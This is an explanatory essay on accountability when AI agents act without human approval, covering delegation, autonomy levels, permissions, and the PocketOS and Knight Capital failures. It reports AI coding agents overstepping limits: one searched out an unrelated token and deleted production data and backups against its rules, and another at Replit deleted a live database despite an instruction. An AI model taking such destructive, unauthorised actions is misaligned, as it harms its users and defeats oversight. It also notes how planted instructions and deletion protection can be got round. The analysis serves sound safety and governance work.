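# Accountability when AI agents take operational decisions without human approval

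## What is handed over when an AI agent is allowed to act

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read. Organisations now use agents to answer customers, change live computer systems, delete data and spend money, often without a person approving the individual action. When an action does harm, someone has to explain it and someone usually has to pay for it. People also have to decide whether the harm came from a mistake at the time or from an earlier decision to let the system act alone. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers all study these questions, but they do not always mean the same thing by "autonomy", "authority" or "responsibility".

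### From answering to acting

In a hypothetical online marketplace, independent sellers offer goods and the marketplace handles payments and complaints. A buyer writes that a £30 lamp arrived with a cracked base. A chatbot can apologise, explain the returns policy and point the buyer to a form, but an employee has to issue the refund. An agent built on the same model can look up the order, check the delivery date against the policy, instruct the payment service to refund the £30 from the seller's balance and tell the buyer the money is on its way.

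*A practical guide to building agents*, by the AI company OpenAI, describes an agent as a model combined with instructions and tools, which are functions that let the software read from other systems or change them. The model runs in a loop, selecting a tool, receiving the result and selecting the next one, until it reaches a stopping point such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. OpenAI does not count simple chatbots as agents, because their models do not control the course of the work.

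The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), found agreement only that agents plan and act over several steps with some independence. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* adds the ability to adapt to changing inputs, and reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several coordinated agents. For accountability, the label matters less than what the system can do, such as issue refunds. A chatbot's mistake usually causes harm through a person who relies on it, but an agent that can issue refunds may send money in error before anyone checks the decision.

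### Task, authority and discretion

Letting an agent act is a form of delegation, which *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines as a transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts and passing them on. Whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of accountability for the outcome.

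Authority here means what an agent is entitled to do on someone's behalf, which can differ from what it can technically do. The marketplace may have decided that its agent can refund up to £100, while the agent's credential would let it refund any sum. A £400 refund would then go through but exceed the agent's authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) formalises this distinction. The mandate determines the agent's authority, independently of the agent's own policy. An action outside the mandate is an authority violation, and an action outside the limits built into the agent is a constraint violation. The £400 refund would be an authority violation but not a constraint violation if whoever configured the agent had entered a limit of £1,000 instead of the £100 the manager had decided on.

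Authority can also be set to expire. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user called Alice allows an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. A separate record names Alice as the agent's owner, and therefore as the person accountable for it.

How much an agent decides within its authority depends heavily on how the request is worded. An agent told to "refund this order" has little to decide, while one told to "sort out this complaint" has to choose between a refund, a replacement and an apology. *Babysitting AI Agents* points out that vague instructions like this give an agent more discretion. The person typing them may not notice how much they have left the agent to decide.

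### Four arrangements

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised, even though it has hardly any reach, while a far more powerful agent has low autonomy if it stops to ask before every step. The marketplace could therefore run the same model, with the same refund tool, in any of four ways.

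| Arrangement | The lamp refund | If the employee does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes | The agent recommends a refund; an employee issues it | No refund |
| The agent acts after approval | The agent prepares the refund, which waits until an employee approves it | No refund |
| The agent acts unless vetoed | The agent announces the refund, which goes out after thirty minutes unless an employee cancels it | The refund goes out |
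| The agent acts alone | The agent issues the refund; an employee may read the log later | The refund goes out |

Approval and veto both let an employee say no. They have separate rows because, as the right-hand column shows, they lead to different outcomes when the employee doesn't respond. If a distracted employee misses the request, the refund is blocked under an approval rule but goes through under a veto rule.

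Published scales divide the range differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" directs all the work. Elsewhere in this field, and from here on, the word means anyone who instructs or supervises the agent at the time.) IMDA uses four levels. Neither scale has a separate level for the veto. The closest is IMDA's collaborative level, where the agent seeks approval at significant steps and a person may also pause it or take over at any time.

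One agent often works under several arrangements at once. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval for payments above a set amount and acts alone below it. Where to draw such lines depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter limits on executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email than on drafting a message. A refund falls in between, since the marketplace can ask for the money back but may not get it.

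### Why organisations give up the approval step

The most obvious reason to let an agent act without approval is volume. If the marketplace receives 20,000 complaints a day and each approval takes two minutes, approvals take about 667 hours a day, or the full shifts of more than eighty employees. IMDA insists that people remain accountable for agents, but calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. Cost and speed are also reasons. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists falling deployment costs and early signs of efficiency gains among the causes of business interest, and expects customers to save time as well.

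The agent may also sometimes judge better. OpenAI recommends agents for work that has too many exceptions for fixed rules to handle well, and gives refund approval as an example. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer might be able to show that, in a particular setting, the information is too complex for the user to follow and the user's intervention may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. However, they also think that the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

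Tomašev and colleagues note that rigorous monitoring adds to the cost of using AI for high-consequence work, perhaps enough to make a human delegate cheaper. In March 2026 the CMA found that businesses were mostly limiting agents to bounded tasks such as refunds, and that agents dealing with consumers commonly passed cases to employees.

### The parties and what each controls

The *developer* builds the model or the agent product and controls its training, built-in safeguards and default settings. Here, one company may have trained the model and another sold the complaints agent. The *deployer* is the marketplace, which connects the agent to the order and payment systems, sets its limits and chooses the arrangement it works under. The *operator* is the employee on the complaints desk, who words the request and, where there is an approval step or a veto, decides whether the action goes ahead.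 The *platform provider* is the company whose service carries out the agent's commands, in this case the payment service. It decides which commands to accept and whether to hold back unusual ones. The *injured third party* may be the lamp seller, who controls none of this and may not know that an agent is involved.

IMDA divides the chain more finely, listing tool suppliers and agent platform suppliers separately, and warns that having so many participants can diffuse accountability. Roles are also divided within the deployer. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders define the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agent, security teams set the baseline protections, and employees use the result.

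### Cause, blame, account and liability

Suppose the lamp complaint goes wrong. The buyer ends the message by saying that everyone who bought this lamp deserves their money back. The employee forwards it to the agent and writes "sort this out". The marketplace allows the agent to act alone, and it refunds all 300 buyers. The seller loses £9,000. Every refund was well under the £100 limit, but nobody had limited the number of refunds. "Who is responsible?" can then mean at least four things.

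Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the loss. The agent's misreading, the employee's vague request, the missing limit and the payment service's prompt execution of 300 commands all contributed. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that tracing causes through such a network may identify a single culprit but more often ends in a compromise, a reasonable judgment about how several contributions combined.

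Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and most writers require an actor who can understand reasons and act on them. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces much confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for the capacity to govern oneself by principles one has reflected on and endorsed. Current agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense, so the agent can be a cause of the seller's loss without being to blame for it. The paper points instead to the people who defined the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. An operations manager who knew about the missing limit and put off fixing it would be an obvious candidate for blame. The case against the employee would be weak, because they wrote what everyone on the desk writes.

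Accountability is narrower than either. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European public bodies, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a superior, a court or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, and a body other than the forum can impose them. They need not follow in every case, but Bovens argues that if they were impossible, the actor would merely be volunteering information. By this definition, publishing the agent's log would not in itself make the marketplace accountable, because it obliges no particular forum to examine anything. The marketplace would come closer if its board summoned the head of operations and had the power to dismiss them. The head of operations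 would have to give the account even if they had joined the week before, caused nothing and deserved no blame.

An AI agent can explain its actions on request, but DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that it cannot be an accountable actor because it does not face consequences. Engineers can retrain the model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but it has no career or professional standing to protect, so these measures alter an artefact without holding anyone to account. One could reply that responsible organisations are enough, as they are with autopilots. DeBardeleben largely agrees, provided the organisation turns its liability into controls before the agent acts, since liability otherwise mostly arrives after the damage. This argument limits how far the definition from Tomašev and colleagues, which includes a transfer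 of accountability, can apply when the delegate is software. The marketplace gave the agent a task and some authority, but people still had to answer for the result.

Finally, liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can fall on a party that did little wrong. If the agent had instead refused refunds that the law guarantees to buyers, the marketplace could not have avoided liability by blaming its supplier. The CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent's conduct as they are for an employee's, even when another company designed or provided the agent. A business that breaches consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and possibly ordered to compensate consumers. The seller's position differs from the buyers', and a claim for the £9,000 might depend on the seller's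 contract with the marketplace.

### Human error and design decisions

Investigators could attribute the lamp case to human error, a design decision, or both. Human error is a slip, mistake or lapse by an individual close to the event, and the employee's "sort this out" might qualify. A design decision is an earlier choice about permissions, approval steps, defaults or limits that determines what the system can do unattended. Here, the agent was allowed to issue refunds alone, with a cap on the amount but none on the number, and the people who decided this may never have seen a complaint about a lamp. Both descriptions can be true, since the careless request cost £9,000 only because the number of refunds was not capped. An approval step would not necessarily make the case simpler. If an employee approved all 300 refunds with one click, that would seem to be an error, but someone would also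 have decided to present them on the screen as a single item. Distinguishing error from design takes more careful tests than asking who used the system last. A finding of error tends to lead to retraining for the employee, while a finding about design tends to lead to a cap on the number of refunds.

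## How an agent gets the power to act

The marketplace's agent could refund 300 lamp buyers because the developer, the marketplace and the payment service had each supplied part of what a refund needs. They made their choices at different times, often without knowing about each other's, and an agent can combine those choices in ways nobody intended.

### Instructions and permissions

An agent's action depends on seven layers. The *model* produces text, including requests to use a tool, and its training makes some requests more likely than others. The developer adds *standing instructions*, or a system prompt, which the model processes with every task. The deployer can often add rules too. The *operator's request* describes the task. Together, these three layers determine what the agent tries to do.

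The other four determine whether the attempt succeeds. *Tools* turn the model's text into commands. A refund tool can only issue refunds, whereas a command line lets an agent run almost any program on a computer and contact almost any service on the internet. *Credentials* give access to those services. A common kind is the token for an application programming interface (API), the channel through which a service takes commands from other software. The token is a string of characters that a program sends with each command. *Confirmation settings* determine which commands wait for approval. The *platform's defaults* determine what an accepted command does, such as whether a deletion is immediate or takes effect after two days.

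A written instruction influences what an agent does but does not guarantee it. The model processes the instruction alongside the request, error messages and any web pages it has opened, and may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one that an attacker has planted. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes limits written in ordinary language as convenient but too unreliable to be the only safeguard, partly because a phrase such as "sensitive data" has no fixed meaning.

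A permission is enforced outside the model. If an agent's token doesn't allow deletion, the service refuses the command, whatever reasoning led to it. Suppose a model obeyed an instruction not to delete files in 999 of every 1,000 situations where deleting them looked useful. Over 10,000 such situations, it would break the instruction about ten times, while the service would block every attempt if the token lacked the permission. A confirmation requirement can be set up either way. "Ask before deleting anything" is an instruction if it appears in the system prompt, but software that holds every deletion until an employee clicks a button works like a permission.

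Permissions are too coarse to control every decision, however. South and colleagues find them well suited to resources such as files and databases, which an administrator can list, but less suited to open-ended tasks. The complaints agent needs permission to issue refunds, but that permission also lets it issue undeserved ones. It therefore still needs instructions to guide what it does within its permissions.

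### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle assignments. It kept its data with a cloud host called Railway and lost that data on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. About thirty hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

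A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking, set out to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of disk storage. It needed a token to do this, so it searched and found one that PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains, in a file unrelated to the task. The agent then sent Railway's API a single command, *volumeDelete*, and Railway's software carried it out. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live, or "production", data along with its backups. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

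On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and restored a three-month-old backup. Some newer clients were still being billed through the payment company Stripe but no longer appeared in PocketOS's own database. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage.

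Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab says all of it was recovered in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in and helped restore it within an hour. That hour can't have started at the deletion, because Crane was still waiting for an answer more than thirty hours afterwards. The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane had feared, but the recovery came too late for Saturday's bookings.

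### Who could have prevented the loss

Someone could have made the loss less likely, or impossible, at almost every layer.

| Layer | Who controlled it | State on 24 April | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic | Chose deletion as a fix | Training that makes a model stop and ask more reliably |
| Standing instructions | Cursor and PocketOS | Rules against guessing and destructive commands | Broader wording, though without any guarantee |
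| Request | The operator at PocketOS | A routine staging task | Very little, since nobody had asked for a deletion |
| Tools | Cursor and PocketOS | The agent could search files and run commands | Confining the agent to the files and services the task needed |
| Credential | PocketOS and Railway | A token with access to the whole account, in a readable file | Storing it elsewhere, or a token valid only for domains |
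| Confirmation | Cursor and Railway | Nobody had to approve the command | Holding deletions until a person approved them |
| Platform defaults | Railway | The API deleted at once | A delay, which Railway's dashboard already had |

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway more than the model. PocketOS had paid for what Crane called the industry's best model and had written explicit safety rules into the project. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems, and a "Plan Mode" that limited agents to reading until someone approved their plan. Crane also cited a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files after its user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team had publicly acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits, but that reply concerned a different incident. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS was using Plan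 Mode on the Friday. If it wasn't, the failure was partly due to a setting that PocketOS could have changed.

The written rules also had a gap. The agent afterwards quoted a rule that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane considers that rule consistent with Cursor's published instructions. Git is a system for tracking versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover deleting a volume through a web API. A sensible reader would apply it to that deletion anyway, but a model may not. In a 2025 thread on Cursor's forum, *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, one user had blamed the way models work rather than Cursor and advised never giving an AI tool write access to production data.

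Crane's most serious complaint against Railway was about the token. The page where PocketOS created it had no warning that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and Crane described every Railway token as effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Even the narrower tokens might not have been enough, because as Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a program can act, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a project token that could change them might also have been able to delete the live database.

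Abdelwahab defended the immediate deletion by saying that automated deployment programs had always relied on commands running once the program had identified itself and sent them. Yet Railway's dashboard, where people click buttons, already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Railway had allowed for human mistakes but had treated commands from software as deliberate. It has since extended the delay to the API, which a reply on its forum confirmed after a customer, sungkhum, asked about changes in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

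Crane also wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. An ordinary second step may not be enough. Amazon's cloud lets customers turn on protection against deletion, but a commenter on The Daily WTF, a site about software mishaps, pointed out that an agent whose credential also lets it turn the protection off only has to make two calls instead of one.

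The companies also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data and that, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all backups. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also keeps offsite disaster backups for every customer, and that the old API route had made the backups look unavailable. If that is right, PocketOS's data existed all weekend, but PocketOS did not know it could be recovered, and apparently neither did the Railway staff it was dealing with.

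PocketOS was also criticized. A user in Railway's forum thread thought customers would be fine as long as they didn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production code. Crane's account describes no such decision. PocketOS had let an agent read some files, and one of them contained a key. Crane also said that PocketOS would never have stored the key if it had known what the key could do. This is a fair defense of storing the key but a weaker one of how PocketOS handled its backups, since it could have read the documentation and kept a recent copy with another company.

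In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a coding platform, and had told its agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. It didn't need to find a key, because the platform had already connected it to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. As at Railway, the main remedy was to change what the platform allowed, since the written instruction had failed.

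### How access spreads

PocketOS's agent had to search for its token, but many agents receive broad access from the start because they run under an employee's account. An agent on a programmer's laptop can typically read whatever the programmer can and use whatever services the programmer is logged in to. This is the easiest setup because nobody has to decide what access the agent needs. Amazon blamed misconfigured access for an outage involving its coding agent, Kiro.

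Access that is safe to give an employee can be riskier to give an agent. Most employees never use most of what their accounts allow. They know that staging and production are different, and they would have to answer for misusing either. DeBardeleben argues that this prospect makes people act more carefully before anything goes wrong. The agent gets the employee's access without the knowledge or the fear of consequences that made it reasonable to give the employee that access.

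South and colleagues give a medical example. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a physician and gives it access to every patient record. One record includes a video assessment, which the agent can't process because it handles only text. The agent produces a diagnosis from the written notes, with a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. The portal could have sent the case for human review if the login had identified an agent and stated its limits.

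Outsiders can also exploit an agent's inherited access. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker without access tricks a program that has valid credentials into misusing them. The lamp buyer had no malicious intent, but the remark that everyone deserved their money back worked in a similar way, because the agent that processed it could issue refunds and the buyer couldn't.

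Access spreads further when agents instruct other agents. Suppose the complaints agent asks a separate payments agent to "settle the lamp complaints". If the payments agent uses its own broader credentials, the request is carried out with more access than the complaints agent has. Tomašev and colleagues add that a model complies with most requests that don't trigger a safety rule, so each agent in a long chain may pass on a slight misreading without questioning it. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to send back to whoever made it, or to a person.

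### Proposals for narrower grants

South and colleagues propose *authenticated delegation*, which lets an online service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents a particular person, and that the person has authorised the action. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind requests such as letting a calendar application read an airline booking. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. This token refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. It can also specify the agent's limits, when the grant expires and how to revoke it. The service checks all three tokens before it acts.

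A user can set an agent's limits in a sentence such as "let the agent edit the projectAlpha folders, but not the financial ones". A model translates this into exact rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. The model can make mistakes that the user may miss, especially in a long list of rules. Asking for approval of every doubtful action instead would lead to "prompt fatigue", where people click yes without reading. South and colleagues also acknowledge that identity providers could track an agent's activity across services, and that some limits work only if the outside service enforces them.

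That last dependency would have been decisive at PocketOS. A delegation token limited to staging would not have worked on the production volume. But the token in the file was a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, and the agent could have used it instead as long as Railway accepted such tokens. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* offers a partial remedy by binding each grant to one agent's identifier, so that a different agent couldn't use a grant it had found. This too works only if the platform checks the identifier and stops accepting older, unbound tokens.

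The framework proposed by Tomašev and colleagues would leave fewer access tokens active when no task needs them. Agents doing routine, reversible work can hold standing permissions. For high-stakes work, an agent receives access only when it needs it and only for the duration of the task, if necessary after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of a job can hand over only the permissions that part requires, and if monitoring detects suspicious behaviour, the system cancels active tokens along the whole chain. The chain can also include "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Software can't pay compensation, so the first option makes sense only if a company takes on the agent's liability.

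This design is untested, and a person or model still has to decide how much access each part of a job needs. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cryptography can prevent an agent from passing on more permissions than it received, but the original choice of scope may still depend on a model. If that scope were too broad, cryptography would not stop the agent from passing the excess permissions on to others.

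Limiting each action separately would not have saved the lamp seller either, because all 300 refunds were within the £100 cap. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that also checks a running total. Before each transaction, the protocol sets aside part of the agent's overall allowance and then issues a single-use credential. With a total limit of £1,000, the agent could have made 33 refunds of £30 before the next one failed, and the seller would have lost £990 instead of £9,000. The paper also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed approval to the contents of a particular transaction so that an agent can't reuse it for a different purchase. Both methods suit payments, where the harm is easy to count. An equivalent allowance is harder to define for deleting databases, where even one deletion may be unacceptable.

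In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how existing identity standards apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate this with commercially available products. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, and records to link an agent's actions to both the agent and the user it acts for. This would help establish what happened when an agent and an employee share an account. They leave open how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. They also ask who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources, since the combined data may be more sensitive than the data from any one source.

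*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the February paper drew over 600 formal responses. In a post based on those comments, NIST described many of the problems as ones that have troubled identity management for decades. Leaving a powerful token in a file is a good example. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. These aim to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers, whereas PocketOS had exposed one to its own agent.

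NIST's project will begin with agents inside an organisation, which can control both the agents and the systems they use, and will leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. A host such as Railway has no such control over the customer-run agents that send it commands. The wider standards for these exchanges are also unfinished. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that several groups at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, were still discussing how to identify agents and trace what people have delegated to them.

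## Machine speed and the time left to intervene

Even an agent with carefully restricted access can usually do some harm. Many organisations count on a person to step in when that happens. Whether that person can act in time depends on how long they need to respond and how soon the harm becomes permanent.

### A test for useful intervention

Someone who intervenes has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and stop the action. They can prevent a harm only if

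*time to notice + understand + decide + stop < time until the harm cannot be undone*

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Suppose an employee had been watching and received an alert five seconds in. If they needed 20 seconds to read it, 30 to work out that the volume held live data, 10 to decide and 5 to cancel the command, they would have finished 70 seconds after the deletion began, about a minute too late. Even an instant alert would have left only nine seconds for everything else. With Railway's 48-hour dashboard delay, the employee would have had 172,800 seconds.

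The deadline for intervening also depends on the harm. At PocketOS, it came sooner for Saturday's bookings than for the data, which Railway later recovered.

Some harms build up gradually, so a late intervention can still prevent part of the damage. At Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, a software fault ran for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and cost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute on average. If staff had taken 15 minutes to stop it (five to notice the fault, five to understand it, three to decide and two to act), Knight would have lost about $150 million at that rate and avoided the other $300 million or so.

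When a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people can exercise judgment only beforehand, when they decide what it may do, how much of it and how fast. Accountability therefore falls on whoever set those limits or failed to set them. An employee assigned to monitor a nine-second deletion has no real opportunity to prevent it. The people who set the limits can fairly be held accountable without having to foresee every fault, because a cap on total spending, for example, limits the loss whatever the cause.

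### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the smaller orders once they had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, and in 2005 moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In 2012 the company wrote code to replace Power Peg for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg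 on.

Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The exchange's programme had not yet begun, so Knight could not use the staged installation to test how the servers handled real orders carrying the flag. When those orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter. SMARS sent millions of smaller orders in response to 212 customer orders, which led to about 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second.

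Knight had warning signs before those 45 minutes began. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about other orders. The emails referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts when the market opened, but Knight's systems did little to help them respond. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the SMARS router. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from. SMARS kept trading while they looked for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code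 from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

Knight had no procedure for halting its SMARS router when it behaved abnormally, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC did not find that disconnecting the router was technically impossible. Knight's staff had the time to intervene that PocketOS lacked, but without an agreed way to stop the router, they spent it diagnosing the problem.

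An automatic stop would have needed far less time. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. If their combined value had grown evenly over the 45 minutes, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

The technician's slip set off the failure, but the SEC's case concerned Knight's controls. The company had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system without considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It paid $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

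### Limits before the trade

That rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explained the rule using the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault took two minutes to detect, the algorithm would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls that act only after a trade were inadequate.

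The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to set credit or capital thresholds in advance and to reject orders that would exceed them, appear to be duplicates, or have implausible prices or sizes. Knight had reviewed its compliance, but mostly by listing existing controls and confirming that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Regulators could hold Knight accountable under the rule for the missing limits, but the rule could not ensure that Knight would recognize the need for them beforehand.

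Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers to keep the controls under their "direct and exclusive control". Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's identifier without any filter, relying on assurances that the customers had their own controls. A broker may still assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for the overall system. Its chief executive must certify the controls every year. A similar rule for cloud hosting would require a company such as Railway to filter out dangerous commands sent by its customers' agents instead of relying on the customers to do so.

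The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm, before deploying a trading algorithm, to cap the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of financial instruments and markets it can trade. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment. A firm that buys the software from a supplier is still fully responsible for meeting the rules.

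Once trading starts, the European Commission also requires firms to count how often an algorithm has applied its strategy. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Their monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds, but at the rate in the SEC's example, an algorithm could place 5,000 orders worth $30 million in that time. Staff can limit later damage once they receive an alert, but only an automatic block can stop those first orders.

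In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued non-binding guidance on these rules, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It observes that some firms use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then act on, often with no human intervention. Under the guidance, firms should account for the risks of such signals when they design their limits. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and may let the order through. It also expects firms to prevent loops by comparing the running total of smaller orders with the original order, a check that could have caught Knight's fault.

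ESMA adds that the rules still apply to an order approved by a trader if an algorithm chose its price, timing or quantity. A firm using a supplier's algorithm must also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, or the firm could be responsible for a system it could not stop.

The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how ten trading firms were applying the same standards. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, but some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned the controls. If an inadequate limit led to a loss, such a firm might struggle to establish who should explain it.

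Guidance on AI agents in US finance is much looser. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees US brokers, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It suggests firms consider where to involve a person, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. It sets no specific limits for agents, but existing rules still apply, so a broker would need Rule 15c3-5 controls on any orders an agent sent to an exchange.

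### What the controls cost

Engineers can apply the same ideas outside trading by giving people more time to respond or by limiting what an agent can do in the meantime. Each method slows or complicates legitimate work.

*Delayed effect* gives someone a chance to cancel an action before it happens. It also slows every legitimate action, such as when a deployment program has to wait two days before it can clear old storage. A delay helps only if someone learns about the pending action. If a database scheduled for deletion keeps working until the delay expires, nothing will seem wrong until it is deleted.

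*Reversible deletion* hides data at once but keeps it recoverable for a period. Work can continue, and a mistaken deletion is soon noticed because the data appears to be gone. The organisation pays for the extra storage, and the data remains even when it needs to be destroyed, for instance because it contains a customer's personal details. The method can't be used to recall an email or a payment.

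*Rate and spending limits* limit the damage from a fault even if no one has diagnosed it. If the marketplace had allowed its agent ten refunds an hour, the 300 lamp refunds would have taken 30 hours, and an employee might have noticed after the first few dozen. But if every lamp really had been defective, some buyers would have waited more than a day for money they were owed. A higher limit would refund these buyers sooner but expose the seller to a larger loss when the refunds are a mistake.

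*Staged rollout* means trying a system on a small part of the work first. The FCA found firms sending small pilot trades and examining the results closely before expanding. This takes time, and rare problems may not appear in a small trial. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google keeps its services running, predicts that traditional trial periods will become a bottleneck as AI speeds up the writing of software. It proposes automated checks that can assess each change more quickly.

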